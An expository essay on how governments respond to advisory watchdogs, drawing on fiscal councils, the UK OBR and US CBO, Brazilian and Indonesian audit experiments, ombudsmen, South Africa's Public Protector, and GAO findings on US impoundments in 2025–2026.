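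Beetsma and colleagues also warn that pressure from a council might encourage a government to hide spending through creative accounting, which would look like compliance in their data. But they counted governments as missing a limit even when the law allowed an exception, which could make the benefit of councils look smaller than it is. Together, the studies make it plausible that councils modestly improve budget forecasts, and possible but unproven that they affect compliance.

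### Rules that governments keep breaking

Even if councils help, many governments still exceed their fiscal limits. According to the IMF, about 60% of advanced economies and 40% of emerging and developing ones failed to comply with their debt rules from 2014 to 2019. For deficit limits, the shares were about 20% and 40%. The working paper behind the IMF's summary gives the same debt figures for 2009 to 2019.

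Alonso and colleagues caution that a country above its limit is not always breaking the rule, because some debt limits bind only at a future date and an escape clause may have suspended others. But they found that countries that exceed their deficit limit by a typical amount take four to five years to return close to their usual level, and that excess debt lasts much longer.

Advanced economies have the most fiscal councils and the highest rate of debt-rule breaches. High debt is one reason countries create councils, and low interest rates let rich countries borrow more, so this pattern does not show that councils fail. It does show that a government can keep breaching a debt rule for years after the breach is published. Voters rarely choose a government on its debt ratio, and lenders tolerated high debt while interest rates were low, so a council's finding could trigger only weak sanctions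 from either group.

The councils expect more breaches. The EU's 2024 reform gave each country a target for the growth of public spending. In a survey between December 2025 and January 2026, just over a quarter of the councils thought their country would fully meet its 2026 target, according to the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026).

### Comply or explain

On 29 April 2024 the EU adopted Directive 2024/1265, which amends its directive on national budgets and requires governments to comply with their fiscal councils' assessments or explain why they don't. Member states had until the end of 2025 to put it into national law, and the European Commission has begun checking whether they did, according to its *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026).

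Most member states had already applied the principle in one situation. The Fiscal Compact, a 2012 treaty, required a response when a country was found to have missed a fiscal rule and had to correct its course. Other assessments, such as a finding that a budget forecast was too optimistic, usually carried no such duty. The directive extends the duty to these assessments.

Whether governments answer fiscal councils depends on habit as much as on law. Danish and Dutch governments answer their long-standing councils by tradition, though no law requires it. Austria's government has committed itself to answering its Fiscal Advisory Council and publishes the answers on the finance ministry's website. But the council reported that in 2024 the official answer took more than two months and attracted no meaningful media attention. By then the budget debate has usually moved on, so opponents can make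 little use of the explanation. A two-week deadline followed by a compulsory parliamentary debate would probably help more than a stricter duty to explain.

Horvath's 2015 surveys of EU councils suggested that governments often failed to follow up adequately on the councils' reports, and he recommended detailed codes of conduct. Beetsma and colleagues described experience with the comply-or-explain duty as mixed and the duty's influence as unclear. The Commission accepts that a legal duty does not guarantee a meaningful reaction. None of this research compares the same country before and after it introduced the duty, which would be the most direct test.

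The directive may make such a test possible, because countries are adopting it at different speeds. Grevesmühl (2025) found in *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play* that in May 2024 virtually all member states still had to make changes to comply with parts of it. In the winter survey, 11 councils were satisfied with their country's progress, 12 reported some but insufficient progress, and two reported none.

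The duty also works only if the council publishes something for the government to answer. A government can remove its council, as Hungary's did after the council criticised its policies. It can also act before the council has had time to report, as the United Kingdom's did in 2022.

### The British mini-budget of 2022

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the British government's official economic and budget forecasts since 2010. The government may disagree with them if it explains why to Parliament. The law required the OBR to publish at least two forecasts a year, but it did not require ministers to wait for one before announcing a new policy.

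On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the finance minister, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year by 2026–27, on top of a costly scheme to hold down energy bills. The OBR had offered to prepare a forecast, but he went ahead without one. The press called the announcement the mini-budget.

The pound fell to a record low against the dollar three days later. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from below 4% to about 5% in less than a week. Many pension funds had used government bonds as security for borrowing, and as bond prices fell they had to sell bonds to raise cash, which drove prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying long-dated bonds to stop this spiral. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the tax cuts three days later, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation on 20 October.

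The missing OBR forecast probably did some damage, since investors could not see how the government expected to pay for its plans and could guess that an independent estimate would look bad. However, investors were also reacting to the size of the tax cuts, high inflation and rising interest rates around the world, and the pension funds' sales made the fall much worse. An OBR forecast would not have removed these other causes. The case shows that investors can learn something from the absence of a respected adviser's opinion, but not how much of the market reaction came from that absence.

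Parliament responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Before ministers announce a measure that would cost at least 1% of GDP in any year, the Treasury must ask the OBR for an assessment. The 2022 tax cuts would have passed this threshold. If ministers announce such a measure before the Treasury has asked, the OBR must inform the parliamentary committee that oversees the Treasury and produce its assessment anyway. Temporary emergency measures are exempt.

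The Act guarantees an assessment, but the government may go ahead with the policy whatever the OBR finds. The guarantee is a valuable protection for an advisory guardian because the government cannot avoid a finding by not asking for one.

### How a cost estimate can stop a bill

Congress created the CBO in 1974 so that it would not have to rely on the president's budget figures. The CBO estimates how a bill would change spending and deficits compared with a baseline, the projected budget if Congress does not pass the bill. Its tax figures come from the Joint Committee on Taxation, another expert staff of Congress. The CBO makes no recommendations, and members may vote for a bill however expensive it is.

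The Congressional Budget Office's estimates gain force because Senate procedure uses budget figures. Congress sets limits on spending and revenue in an annual budget plan. If a bill exceeds them, any senator can raise a point of order, an objection that the bill breaks the rules. Waiving it generally takes 60 of 100 votes. A majority that could otherwise pass the bill may therefore have to find votes from the other party or change the bill.

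The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, applies the same mechanism to reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority because the rules limit how long senators can debate it. In return, the Byrd rule restricts what such a bill may contain. A senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or to one that would raise deficits after the period the budget plan covers, usually ten years, without offsetting savings in the same part of the bill. The presiding officer rules on the objection, normally following the advice of the Senate's non-partisan parliamentarian. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

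A CBO estimate published in a newspaper does not change a bill, but the same estimate behind a successful point of order removes a provision unless a large majority restores it. In 2017, for example, Republicans used reconciliation to cut taxes without any Democratic votes. Permanent cuts to most personal taxes would have been open to a point of order under the Byrd rule, so they set those cuts to expire after 2025.

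In 2025 Republicans wanted to make the 2017 tax cuts permanent, again through reconciliation. The usual baseline follows current law, under which the cuts were due to end, so extending them counted as a large cost that would continue beyond the ten-year period. The Republicans had 53 senators and would have needed seven Democrats to waive an objection to that long-term cost.

The Congressional Budget Act leaves the estimates used for enforcement to the budget committees, which normally adopt the CBO's figures. Lindsey Graham, the chair of the Senate Budget Committee, used this authority to choose a baseline that assumed the 2017 tax cuts would continue, so extending them counted as costing nothing. The CBO estimated that the Senate bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years on the usual baseline, and would reduce them by about $0.5 trillion on Graham's. The Senate backed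 his choice by 53 votes to 47 and passed the bill on 1 July 2025 with the vice-president's casting vote.

There was a serious argument for Graham's baseline. For most taxpayers, the extension would have prevented a tax rise rather than delivered a new cut. The usual baseline also assumes that most large spending programmes continue after their authorisation runs out, but doesn't assume the same for temporary tax cuts. The objection is that switching baselines between 2017 and 2025 hides most of the cost. Suppose a tax cut costs 100 a year and Congress first enacts it for eight years, at an official cost of 800. If Congress then makes the cut permanent and measures this against a baseline that already includes it, the extension counts as costing zero. The official estimates would add up to 800 for a policy that costs 100 every year indefinitely.

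The bill passed even though newspapers widely reported the CBO's $3.3 trillion estimate. Publicity alone did not stop the tax cuts, although it may have influenced their details. Senators did remove or rewrite several other provisions, including a plan to sell federal land, after the parliamentarian advised that they broke the Byrd rule.

### Rules that refer to advice

Advice can bind a government when another rule attaches a consequence to it. The adviser's own powers need not change. The strength of the effect depends on what the other rule requires:

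| Advice | Rule that refers to it | What a government can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian Planning Bureau's budget forecast | None | Use its own figures without giving reasons |
| EU council's finding that a country missed a fiscal rule | Comply or explain | Give its reasons and carry on |
| OBR assessment of a large tax or spending measure | Budget Responsibility Act 2024 | Carry on, but the assessment appears anyway |
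| CBO estimate for a reconciliation bill | Byrd rule | Find 60 senators, change the bill or change the baseline |
| Belgian Planning Bureau's economic forecast | Legal duty to use it | Nothing, unless the law changes |

A parliament could treat a constitutional guardian's findings in the same way, for example by requiring a three-fifths majority for any bill that the guardian has found unconstitutional. The guardian would still only publish its findings, and elected members could still pass the bill, but a narrow majority would have to persuade some of its opponents or amend the text. A mistaken finding could also stop a lawful bill that had 55% support, so errors would do more harm than if the findings were purely advisory, though less than if the guardian had a veto.

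A rule like this also gives governments a reason to manipulate whatever the advice depends on. Beetsma and colleagues found that stronger fiscal rules went with more optimistic official budget forecasts, possibly because an optimistic forecast makes a budget appear to comply. The Senate achieved the same result more openly by changing its baseline. A government could similarly influence a constitutional guardian by controlling the facts and questions it receives. If the interior ministry writes the only description of a surveillance programme that the guardian may review, the ministry can leave out the unlawful part and obtain a favourable finding. The rule that gives the advice its force would therefore also have to let the guardian choose what to review and collect its own evidence.

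## Auditors-general and ombudsmen

Auditors-general and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against public bodies) can usually demand the files they need, but most can only publish a finding and recommend a remedy. The best evidence of what publication achieves comes from research on audits in Brazil, where the government chose at random whom the auditors would visit, and in Indonesia, where a researcher did. South Africa provides evidence of what happens when an ombudsman's powers change, because its courts ruled in 2015 and 2016 that the remedies of its ombudsman, the Public Protector, could bind the government.

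### From a file to a published finding

The British National Audit Office chooses a subject, such as a late rail project, examines the department's records and interviews its staff. It checks the facts in its draft with the department and then publishes the report. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs, questions the responsible officials in public and makes recommendations, and the government replies in writing, normally within two months. The auditors may judge whether a department spent its money well but not whether its policy was a good idea, and their report does not cancel contracts or recover payments.

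Some audit offices have more power. Several countries in continental Europe and Latin America have a court of accounts that can penalise officials, and Chile's Comptroller General checks many government decrees for legality before they take effect. The US Government Accountability Office reports to Congress, and in 2025 the administration disregarded its findings on withheld funds.

An ombudsman usually starts from a complaint. The European Ombudsman, who covers EU institutions, accepts a complaint only after the complainant has given the institution a chance to reply. If the complaint has merit, the Ombudsman can propose a solution. If the institution refuses, the Ombudsman can find maladministration (poor or improper administration, whether or not it broke a law) and recommend a remedy. The institution then has three months to answer. The last step is a special report to the European Parliament,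 which can pass a resolution but cannot order the institution to comply.

### Audit reports before a Brazilian election

In 2003 Brazil's federal internal control office, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), began auditing how municipalities spent federal money, choosing the municipalities by public lottery. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each one, reading accounts, inspecting building work and hearing complaints from residents. The CGU sent the report to the federal court of accounts, public prosecutors and the municipal council, and released a summary to the media. In São Francisco do Conde the auditors found that the municipality had paid 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million. It later emerged that the contractor had given the mayor and his family an apartment.

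Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used the lottery to test whether voters act on such reports. Among 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in October 2004, they compared those audited before the vote with those audited afterwards. Because the timing was random, the two groups should have differed only in what voters could learn before the election. For each municipality, they counted the cases of rigged procurement, diverted funds and inflated invoices in the audit report.

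On average, mayors audited before the vote were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win again, well within the margin of error, but this average combined gains for some mayors with losses for others. About 53% of mayors won again when an audit before the election found no corruption, compared with about 20% when it found three violations. Among mayors audited after the election, the re-election rate was close to 40% whatever the auditors found. Voters seem to have expected about one violation, which was the median, and to have punished only mayors who exceeded it.

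In the researchers' preferred estimate, a report of two violations cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, and a report of three cut it by almost 14. That estimate excludes 11 municipalities with more than five violations, and even then it is significant only at the 10% level. Including them in the same model roughly halves the effect, which could then be due to chance. A more flexible model that includes them gives a fall of nearly 18 points at three violations. The evidence that voters punished corrupt mayors is therefore reasonably good, but the size of the punishment is uncertain.

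Local radio strengthened the effect. In towns with one AM station, a report of two violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report in a town with local radio raised it by 17. Radio stations were not assigned by lottery, so these towns may have differed in other ways, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences in education, population and political competition. Politicians also publicised the findings. In the small town of Viçosa, the challenger spread the audit report with pamphlets and a large screen in the centre, and won by 200 votes.

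A constitutional guardian could expect the weakest response from voters who already assume that their government breaks the constitution. The guardian might also help governments that obey the rules, since voters rewarded mayors whom the auditors had cleared.

### Why audited municipalities became less corrupt

The lottery picked some municipalities more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities facing their first audit with others that had already been audited. Those with an earlier audit committed about 8% fewer acts of corruption, but mismanagement did not measurably change. The average municipality received 15 million reais a year from the federal government, and auditors found that about 30% of audited funds had been diverted, so an 8% reduction saved roughly 355,000 reais a year in each municipality.

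Nearby mayors also responded if they were likely to hear the news. Each additional audited neighbour reduced a municipality's corruption by 7.5% if it had an AM radio station and by 10.4% if it had local television. The researchers found no such effect in municipalities without local media.

An earlier audit also made a police operation or a mayor's conviction for corruption about 20% more likely, adding around 30 cases to the 140 expected without audits. Most of the increase came in municipalities that were the seat of a judicial district.

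To find out why corruption fell, Avis and colleagues built a model in which mayors steal less if they expect to lose votes or face other consequences. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so those in their second term cannot seek immediate re-election. If they still steal less when they think an audit is likely, something other than the next mayoral election must be restraining them. Using the model, the researchers attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to legal discipline and 28% to electoral discipline. Less than 1% came from voters replacing corrupt mayors with more honest ones.

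That last figure is consistent with the results of the 2004 election. Only about 3% of the sample were second-term mayors whose first term had been audited, so voters had few chances to improve the overall figure by voting. Within that group, voters' choices lowered corruption by 2.4%.

The 72% is less precise than it looks. "Legal discipline" covers every consequence other than lost votes, which may include shame or a damaged reputation. The model also depends on assumptions about how mayors estimated their chance of being audited, and simpler comparisons between groups of mayors had large margins of error. However, the model implies that an audit raises the chance of legal action by 21%, very close to the 20% measured separately from police and court records.

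Electoral pressure may also fade. Avis and colleagues cite research on Puerto Rico, where publishing audit reports just before an election reduced corruption at first, but the effect had disappeared by later rounds of audits. Politicians there could predict when the auditors would come. Brazil's audit lottery prevented such predictions, which is a reason for a guardian to review all acts or choose which to review at random.

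### Audits of Indonesian village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a road with money from a national programme. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned after the money was awarded, but before building began, that their project was certain to be audited and that the auditors would present their findings at an open village meeting.

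To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. His team asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to see how much material disappears in normal construction.

About 28% of the reported spending on the road was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that were. Olken estimates the effect at around eight percentage points, although one version of the analysis gives a smaller fall that could be due to chance. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that had already had an interim audit did no better than those still waiting for one. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have caused the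 fall.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually missing receipts or skipped tender procedures, which don't prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and officials had more reason to fear having to return money in public, losing future projects or losing an election. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, reducing the missing share to about 6%.

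Officials may also have switched to a form of favouritism that the auditors did not check, because more project jobs went to officials' relatives in villages that expected an audit. A government could respond to a constitutional guardian in the same way. If the guardian reviewed only bills, ministers could move doubtful provisions into decrees.

The same experiment tested whether villagers could monitor officials themselves. Hundreds of written invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for their spending, and residents of some villages also received anonymous comment forms. On average, neither measure significantly reduced the missing money. The missing share of labour spending did fall in villages that received invitations, probably because workers knew what they had been paid. Larger meetings were a poor substitute for an investigator because few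 villagers could tell how much gravel lay under a road.

### Publishing without a prosecutor

The auditors in these studies could not stop a payment or remove a mayor, so their power was close to that of an advisory guardian. Their audits still reduced corruption, but other people could punish what they found. In the Brazilian model, legal discipline lowered corruption by 13.8%. Electoral discipline lowered it by 5.3%, and only among first-term mayors.

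Many breaches of a constitution, unlike theft of public money, are not crimes, so prosecutors will not normally pursue a government that regulates by decree something the constitution reserves for parliament. If no court can hear the case either, an advisory guardian has to rely on reputation, protest and the weaker electoral channel. It would have a better chance where citizens can sue and judges can annul the decree, because the court would then take the place of the prosecutor.

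The audited officials were also in a weak position, because they ran towns and villages and could not abolish or defund the national government that employed the auditors. A constitutional guardian has to check the national government itself, which may control the guardian's budget and appointments. The same power would therefore probably achieve less at the top of a state than it did in Brazil and Indonesia. The results also don't compare these auditors with ones who could block spending, so they cannot show how much of a veto's benefit publication would deliver.

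### What ombudsmen's acceptance rates leave out

Ombudsmen report that governments usually do what they ask. According to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2025), EU institutions accepted 82% of the office's proposals overall and 83% in cases of public importance. The report labels these as the previous year's results, so they probably cover inquiries closed in 2023. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which handles complaints about councils and care providers, reports about 99% compliance with its recommendations in recent years.

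Both figures give every recommendation the same weight. A council that refunds a £200 parking charge adds as much to the rate as one that rewrites its policy on housing homeless families. The English office often agrees the remedy with the council before issuing its decision, which makes a refusal unlikely. This is sensible for the person who complained, but the rate then partly measures how well the office predicts what a council will accept.

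The European Ombudsman's figures combine formal recommendations with proposed solutions and milder suggestions. In 2019 institutions reacted positively to 93 of 118 proposals, or 79%. The European Commission, which has the most power and receives the most proposals, accepted 53 of 71, or 75%. The other institutions together accepted 40 of 47, or 85%.

Many disputes end before a formal finding. Institutions settled the matter in 61.1% of the inquiries that the European Ombudsman closed in 2024, and the Ombudsman found no maladministration in 15.5%, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman*. Some of these settlements concern problems that are easy to fix, such as a late reply. But the possibility of a published finding may have prompted them, so the acceptance rate can also understate an ombudsman's influence.

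An institution can also reply positively to an ombudsman without fully complying. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes an inquiry into the EU's asylum agency, which had released two of 76 documents about reception conditions in Cyprus. The agency then released 64 more, leaving ten undisclosed. In another case the Commission gave wide access to the minutes of a cybersecurity group, but took almost a year to answer the request for a review. In 2024 the European Parliament unanimously backed a special report on such delays, and the Ombudsman was still investigating them in 2025.

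The Commission has also rejected advice outright. In 2024 the Ombudsman found that the Commission took far too long to decide whether companies could go on using particularly dangerous chemicals. The delay benefits companies waiting for a decision. The Commission did not act on the recommendation to review its internal procedures, and it refused to promptly dismiss applications that contained too little information. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry and repeated the criticism.

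An institution can even accept a recommendation without changing the act that prompted it. In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the Commission had not followed parts of its own law-making rules when it prepared urgent proposals on corporate sustainability, farming and migrant smuggling, including by failing to justify the urgency fully to the public. Her two recommendations concerned how the Commission should prepare future proposals. If the Commission accepts both, the acceptance rate will rise, but the proposals it prepared improperly will still be before the legislature or already law.

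Following up on advice takes resources that a small office may lack. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026) noted in March 2026 that staff were still finalising a short report on what institutions had done with the Ombudsman's suggestions. A more useful measure for a constitutional guardian would weight each finding by seriousness and record whether the government changed the act in question and how long that took.

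### When a minister may reject a finding

English law gives an ombudsman's finding some legal weight without making it binding. The leading case is *R (Bradley) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, which the Court of Appeal decided in February 2008. It arose from the collapse of company pension schemes, in which tens of thousands of people lost some or all of their pensions. In 2006 the Parliamentary Ombudsman, Ann Abraham, found that official leaflets had given an incomplete and misleading picture of how safe these schemes were. She recommended that the government consider restoring the lost pensions. The government rejected the finding about the leaflets and most of her recommendations, and four scheme members went to court.

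The Court of Appeal held that the law creating the Ombudsman did not oblige a minister to accept her findings. But a minister could not reject a finding merely because he had reached a different, reasonable view of the same facts. He needed a reason for preferring his view to hers, because Parliament had set up an independent office to investigate complaints. By this standard, rejecting the finding about the leaflets was irrational.

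Suppose an ombudsman finds that a leaflet misled readers, and the minister thinks most readers would have understood it. Under *Bradley*, the minister cannot reject the finding merely because he disagrees, even if both views are reasonable. He could reject it if he showed that the ombudsman had overlooked a warning printed on the front page. This rule goes further than a duty to comply or explain, because a court can examine the explanation and quash the minister's decision.

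The ruling protects an ombudsman's findings much better than the remedies the ombudsman recommends. A minister may accept that a department did wrong but still decide that compensation would cost too much. In 2024 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman found that the government had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s that their state pension age was rising, and recommended payments of between £1,000 and £2,950 each. That December the government admitted maladministration and apologised, but refused to pay compensation, which could have cost up to £10.5 billion.

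Political pressure can also produce a remedy that the law does not require. In December 2007, two months before the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bradley*, the government announced a much more generous scheme for people who had lost company pensions. They had campaigned for years, and the Ombudsman's report and the lawsuit strengthened their case. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

English law treats local councils more strictly than ministers. Since a 1988 case involving Eastleigh council, courts have held that a council must accept the local ombudsman's findings unless a court overturns them, although it may decline a recommended remedy. The 99% compliance rate is therefore for an ombudsman whose findings carry more legal weight than those of the ombudsman who investigates ministers.

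### South Africa's Public Protector

South Africa's 1996 constitution allows the Public Protector to investigate improper conduct in government, report on it and "take appropriate remedial action". For almost two decades it was unclear whether the government had to carry out that action.

In March 2014 Thuli Madonsela, then the Public Protector, published *Secure in Comfort*, a report on building work at President Jacob Zuma's private home in Nkandla. The state had spent about 215 million rand on the home in the name of security, and the total was likely to reach 246 million. Madonsela found that some of the work, including a swimming pool, a visitor centre, an amphitheatre, a cattle enclosure and a chicken run, had nothing to do with security. She concluded that Zuma and his family had benefited improperly. As a remedy, she required him to repay a reasonable part of the cost of these features,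 which the Treasury would help calculate, and to reprimand the ministers responsible.

Zuma did not pay, even after Madonsela's findings had dominated the news for more than a year. The government instead commissioned a report from his police minister, Nathi Nhleko, which in 2015 defended the swimming pool as a reservoir for fighting fires and concluded that the president owed nothing. The National Assembly, in which Zuma's party held a majority, endorsed it.

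The courts were meanwhile considering the legal question in a separate dispute about the public broadcaster, SABC. Madonsela had found serious irregularities in the appointment and pay of a senior executive, and SABC promoted him instead of disciplining him. In 2014 the High Court, drawing on *Bradley*, held that her remedies were not binding, but that a public body needed rational reasons to reject them. The Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed in October 2015. It considered the English approach unsuitable for an office created by the constitution, and ruled that a body that objected to a remedy had to ask a court to set it aside.

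The Constitutional Court settled the question on 31 March 2016, in a case that two opposition parties had brought over Nkandla. Writing for a unanimous court, Chief Justice Mogoeng Mogoeng explained that whether a remedy binds depends on its wording and on what is appropriate in the circumstances, so some remedies remain recommendations. Madonsela's order to repay was binding. The president could have challenged it in court, but he could not rely on his minister's report to disregard it, and the National Assembly could not release him from it. The court held that the president and the Assembly had both acted inconsistently with the constitution.

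The Treasury set the amount at about 7.8 million rand, and Zuma paid it in September 2016, two and a half years after the report. This was about 3% of the expected total cost, because the order covered only the features unrelated to security. A motion to remove him from office had failed that April by 233 votes to 143. The binding power led to repayment when publicity had not, but Zuma's political position still depended on his party.

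The ruling reversed the default for every later report that contained a binding remedy. Someone who disagreed now had to go to court, and several people did:

| Report | Main remedy or finding | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| State capture, 2016 | The president must appoint a commission of inquiry under a judge chosen by the chief justice | Upheld in 2017 |
| Bank rescue, 2017 | Recover 1.125 billion rand from the bank Absa, and amend the constitution to change the central bank's mandate | Set aside in 2017 and 2018 |
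| Vrede dairy project, 2018 | Discipline officials over a failed farm scheme | Set aside in 2019 because the investigation was inadequate |
| President Ramaphosa's campaign, 2019 | He had misled parliament about a donation | Set aside in 2020, a decision that the Constitutional Court upheld in 2021 |

Madonsela's last major report, on state capture, concerned the influence of the Gupta family over Zuma's government. It required Zuma to appoint a commission of inquiry, but he objected that only he could decide whether to appoint one and who should lead it. After losing in the High Court, he announced the commission in January 2018, and it held public hearings from August 2018 to August 2021. An advisory Public Protector could have recommended the same inquiry, but Zuma would have had little reason to set up an investigation into himself.

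The other three reports came from Busisiwe Mkhwebane, who succeeded Madonsela in October 2016. Her attempt to change the central bank's mandate was a clear false alarm. The constitution leaves the decision to amend it to parliament, so she had no authority to order an amendment. Her proposal would have had no legal effect as advice, but because it was a binding remedy, the central bank had to go to court. The rand fell by about 2% on the day of the report, though a recommendation from her might also have alarmed investors.

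Courts limited the harm from such mistakes. In 2020 the Constitutional Court confirmed that judges could suspend a remedy while they considered a challenge, under the ordinary test for interim orders. The High Court also ordered Mkhwebane to pay 15% of the central bank's legal costs personally, and the Constitutional Court upheld that order in 2019. The majority found that she had not been honest about her investigation.

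President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended Public Protector Busisiwe Mkhwebane in June 2022. In September 2023, about a month before her term was due to end, the National Assembly voted 318 to 43 to remove her, well over the two-thirds majority that the constitution requires. By then the office had lost much of the trust it had gained under Madonsela. Polls are a poor guide to the cause, because South Africans were also losing trust in parliament, the presidency and other institutions in those years. The judgments are a more direct explanation, since judges had repeatedly found serious errors in her work and the Constitutional Court majority in 2019 had questioned her honesty.

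An advisory Public Protector could have written the same reports and damaged the office's reputation with them, so the binding power is not to blame for those errors. However, it made each error more harmful to the people affected and gave politicians a stronger reason to care about who held the office. Mkhwebane's appointment had required the support of 60% of the National Assembly, but that safeguard did not prevent an unsuitable choice.

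South Africa's parliament used a more gradual design when it strengthened the Auditor-General's powers in 2018. The Auditor-General first notifies the responsible official of an irregularity likely to cause a serious loss. If the official does not take suitable action, the audit report recommends specific steps and sets a deadline. If the official ignores those recommendations, the Auditor-General can order binding remedial action and, as a last resort, make the official personally liable for the money. Officials can therefore respond before any order is issued, and can avoid one by correcting the problem.

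## Findings a government ignored: withheld funds in the United States, 2025 and 2026

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026), citing Federal News Network, reports that by December 2026 GAO had found 12 cases in which President Donald Trump's budget office had illegally withheld money that Congress had approved. The administration rejected GAO's reasoning and did not consider itself bound by it. GAO can sue to release withheld money, a power that few audit offices have, but it had not done so. It therefore had to rely mainly on publicity to influence an administration whose party controlled both houses of Congress.

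### The Impoundment Control Act

Under the US constitution, no money may leave the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law. An impoundment occurs when the executive delays or withholds appropriated money. President Richard Nixon repeatedly impounded money for programmes he disliked, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* describes the two kinds that the Act allows. A deferral delays spending, at most until the fiscal year ends on 30 September. The president may defer money to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency, or where another law permits it, but not because he opposes the programme. A rescission cancels the money. The president may propose one for any reason, but only Congress can enact it.

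To do either, the president must notify Congress in a "special message". After proposing a rescission, he may hold the money for 45 days, not counting long recesses, and must then release it unless Congress has passed a rescission bill. Such bills move quickly because senators cannot filibuster them. In July 2025 Congress used this procedure to approve about $9 billion in cuts that Trump had requested.

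If the president keeps the money anyway, the Comptroller General can sue in the federal district court in Washington, but must first report to Congress and let 25 days of session pass. Elmer Staats is the only Comptroller General to have used this power. In 1975 he sued over about $264 million for a housing programme. The Ford administration released the money, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the constitution allowed him to sue.

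### How a late proposal reverses the default

Suppose an agency has $100 million that it must commit by 30 September. If the president proposes a rescission on 1 March and Congress does not act, the hold ends in the spring and the agency still has months to use the money. In a pocket rescission, he proposes it so late, for example on 25 September, that the hold is still running when the agency's authority to commit the money expires.

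| | Proposal in March | Proposal five days before the money expires |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | The agency gets the money | The money expires |
| Support the president needs | A majority in both houses to pass his cut | A third of either house to sustain his veto of a bill that protects the money |
| Can the Comptroller General sue in time? | Yes, if Congress sits long enough | No, because the 25-day wait outlasts the money |

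The president needs majorities in both houses to cancel money in March, but in September he needs only 34 of the 100 senators to keep Congress from overriding his veto of a bill to save it. He may not need even those votes, since Congress can rarely pass a bill in five days.

### The foreign aid case of 2025

On 6 August 2025 GAO published *What is a "Pocket Rescission" and is It Legal?*, which explained that the law does not allow pocket rescissions. About three weeks later Trump used one to withhold $4.9 billion in foreign aid. Boston 25 News reported that no president had used one for nearly 50 years.

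Organisations that deliver foreign aid had already sued over Trump's January freeze of the aid programmes and won a temporary order in February, according to a summary by Public Citizen (2025), an advocacy group that opposed the freeze. On 3 September a district judge ordered the executive to commit about $10.5 billion of aid before the funds expired. That sum included $4 billion of the proposed rescission. The other $900 million of the rescission, mostly payments to the United Nations and other international bodies, was outside the case.

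In *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order four days before the deadline. It held that the government had made a sufficient showing, at this early stage, that the Impoundment Control Act barred the organisations from suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. It also gave weight to the harm the order might do to the president's conduct of foreign affairs. The Court said its ruling was not a final decision on the merits.

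Justice Elena Kagan dissented with two colleagues. She pointed to a clause in the 1974 Act under which nothing in it affects the claims of any party to a lawsuit about an impoundment, which is hard to reconcile with a reading that bars such suits. *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to withhold billions in foreign-aid funding* (Howe, 2025) reports that Kagan also thought the justices should have let the lower courts go first, because no appeals court had yet ruled on the question. The majority's order was provisional, but the $4 billion still expired.

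### The second pocket rescission

On 25 September 2026 Trump proposed cancelling $810 million from 11 accounts, this time for domestic programmes. Most of it was for services to refugees and unaccompanied migrant children. The rest included education grants, a Justice Department office that works to ease racial tension, and advice for homebuyers. The House had already left Washington until after the November elections.

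GAO replied the following Tuesday, one day before the money expired. It concluded in a letter to congressional leaders, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), that the Act permits only temporary withholding and that the president must release the money unless Congress cancels it. GAO took no position on whether the programmes were worth funding.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, dismissed the letter the same day and called GAO "hyper partisan". White House officials had already made clear that they did not feel bound by a congressional agency. Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) predicted that the letter would have little practical effect unless GAO went to court.

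Housing charities sued on the day GAO published its letter. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026) reported that California and six other states followed on Wednesday, as did an association of education grantees. The states argue that cancelling money by message violates the separation of powers and the constitutional process for making law, in which both houses pass a bill and present it to the president. The National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed with the other housing groups, also alleges that the administration was punishing the groups for their past speech. That claim does not depend on the 1974 Act, so it may survive even if the Supreme Court's preliminary view of who can sue becomes final.

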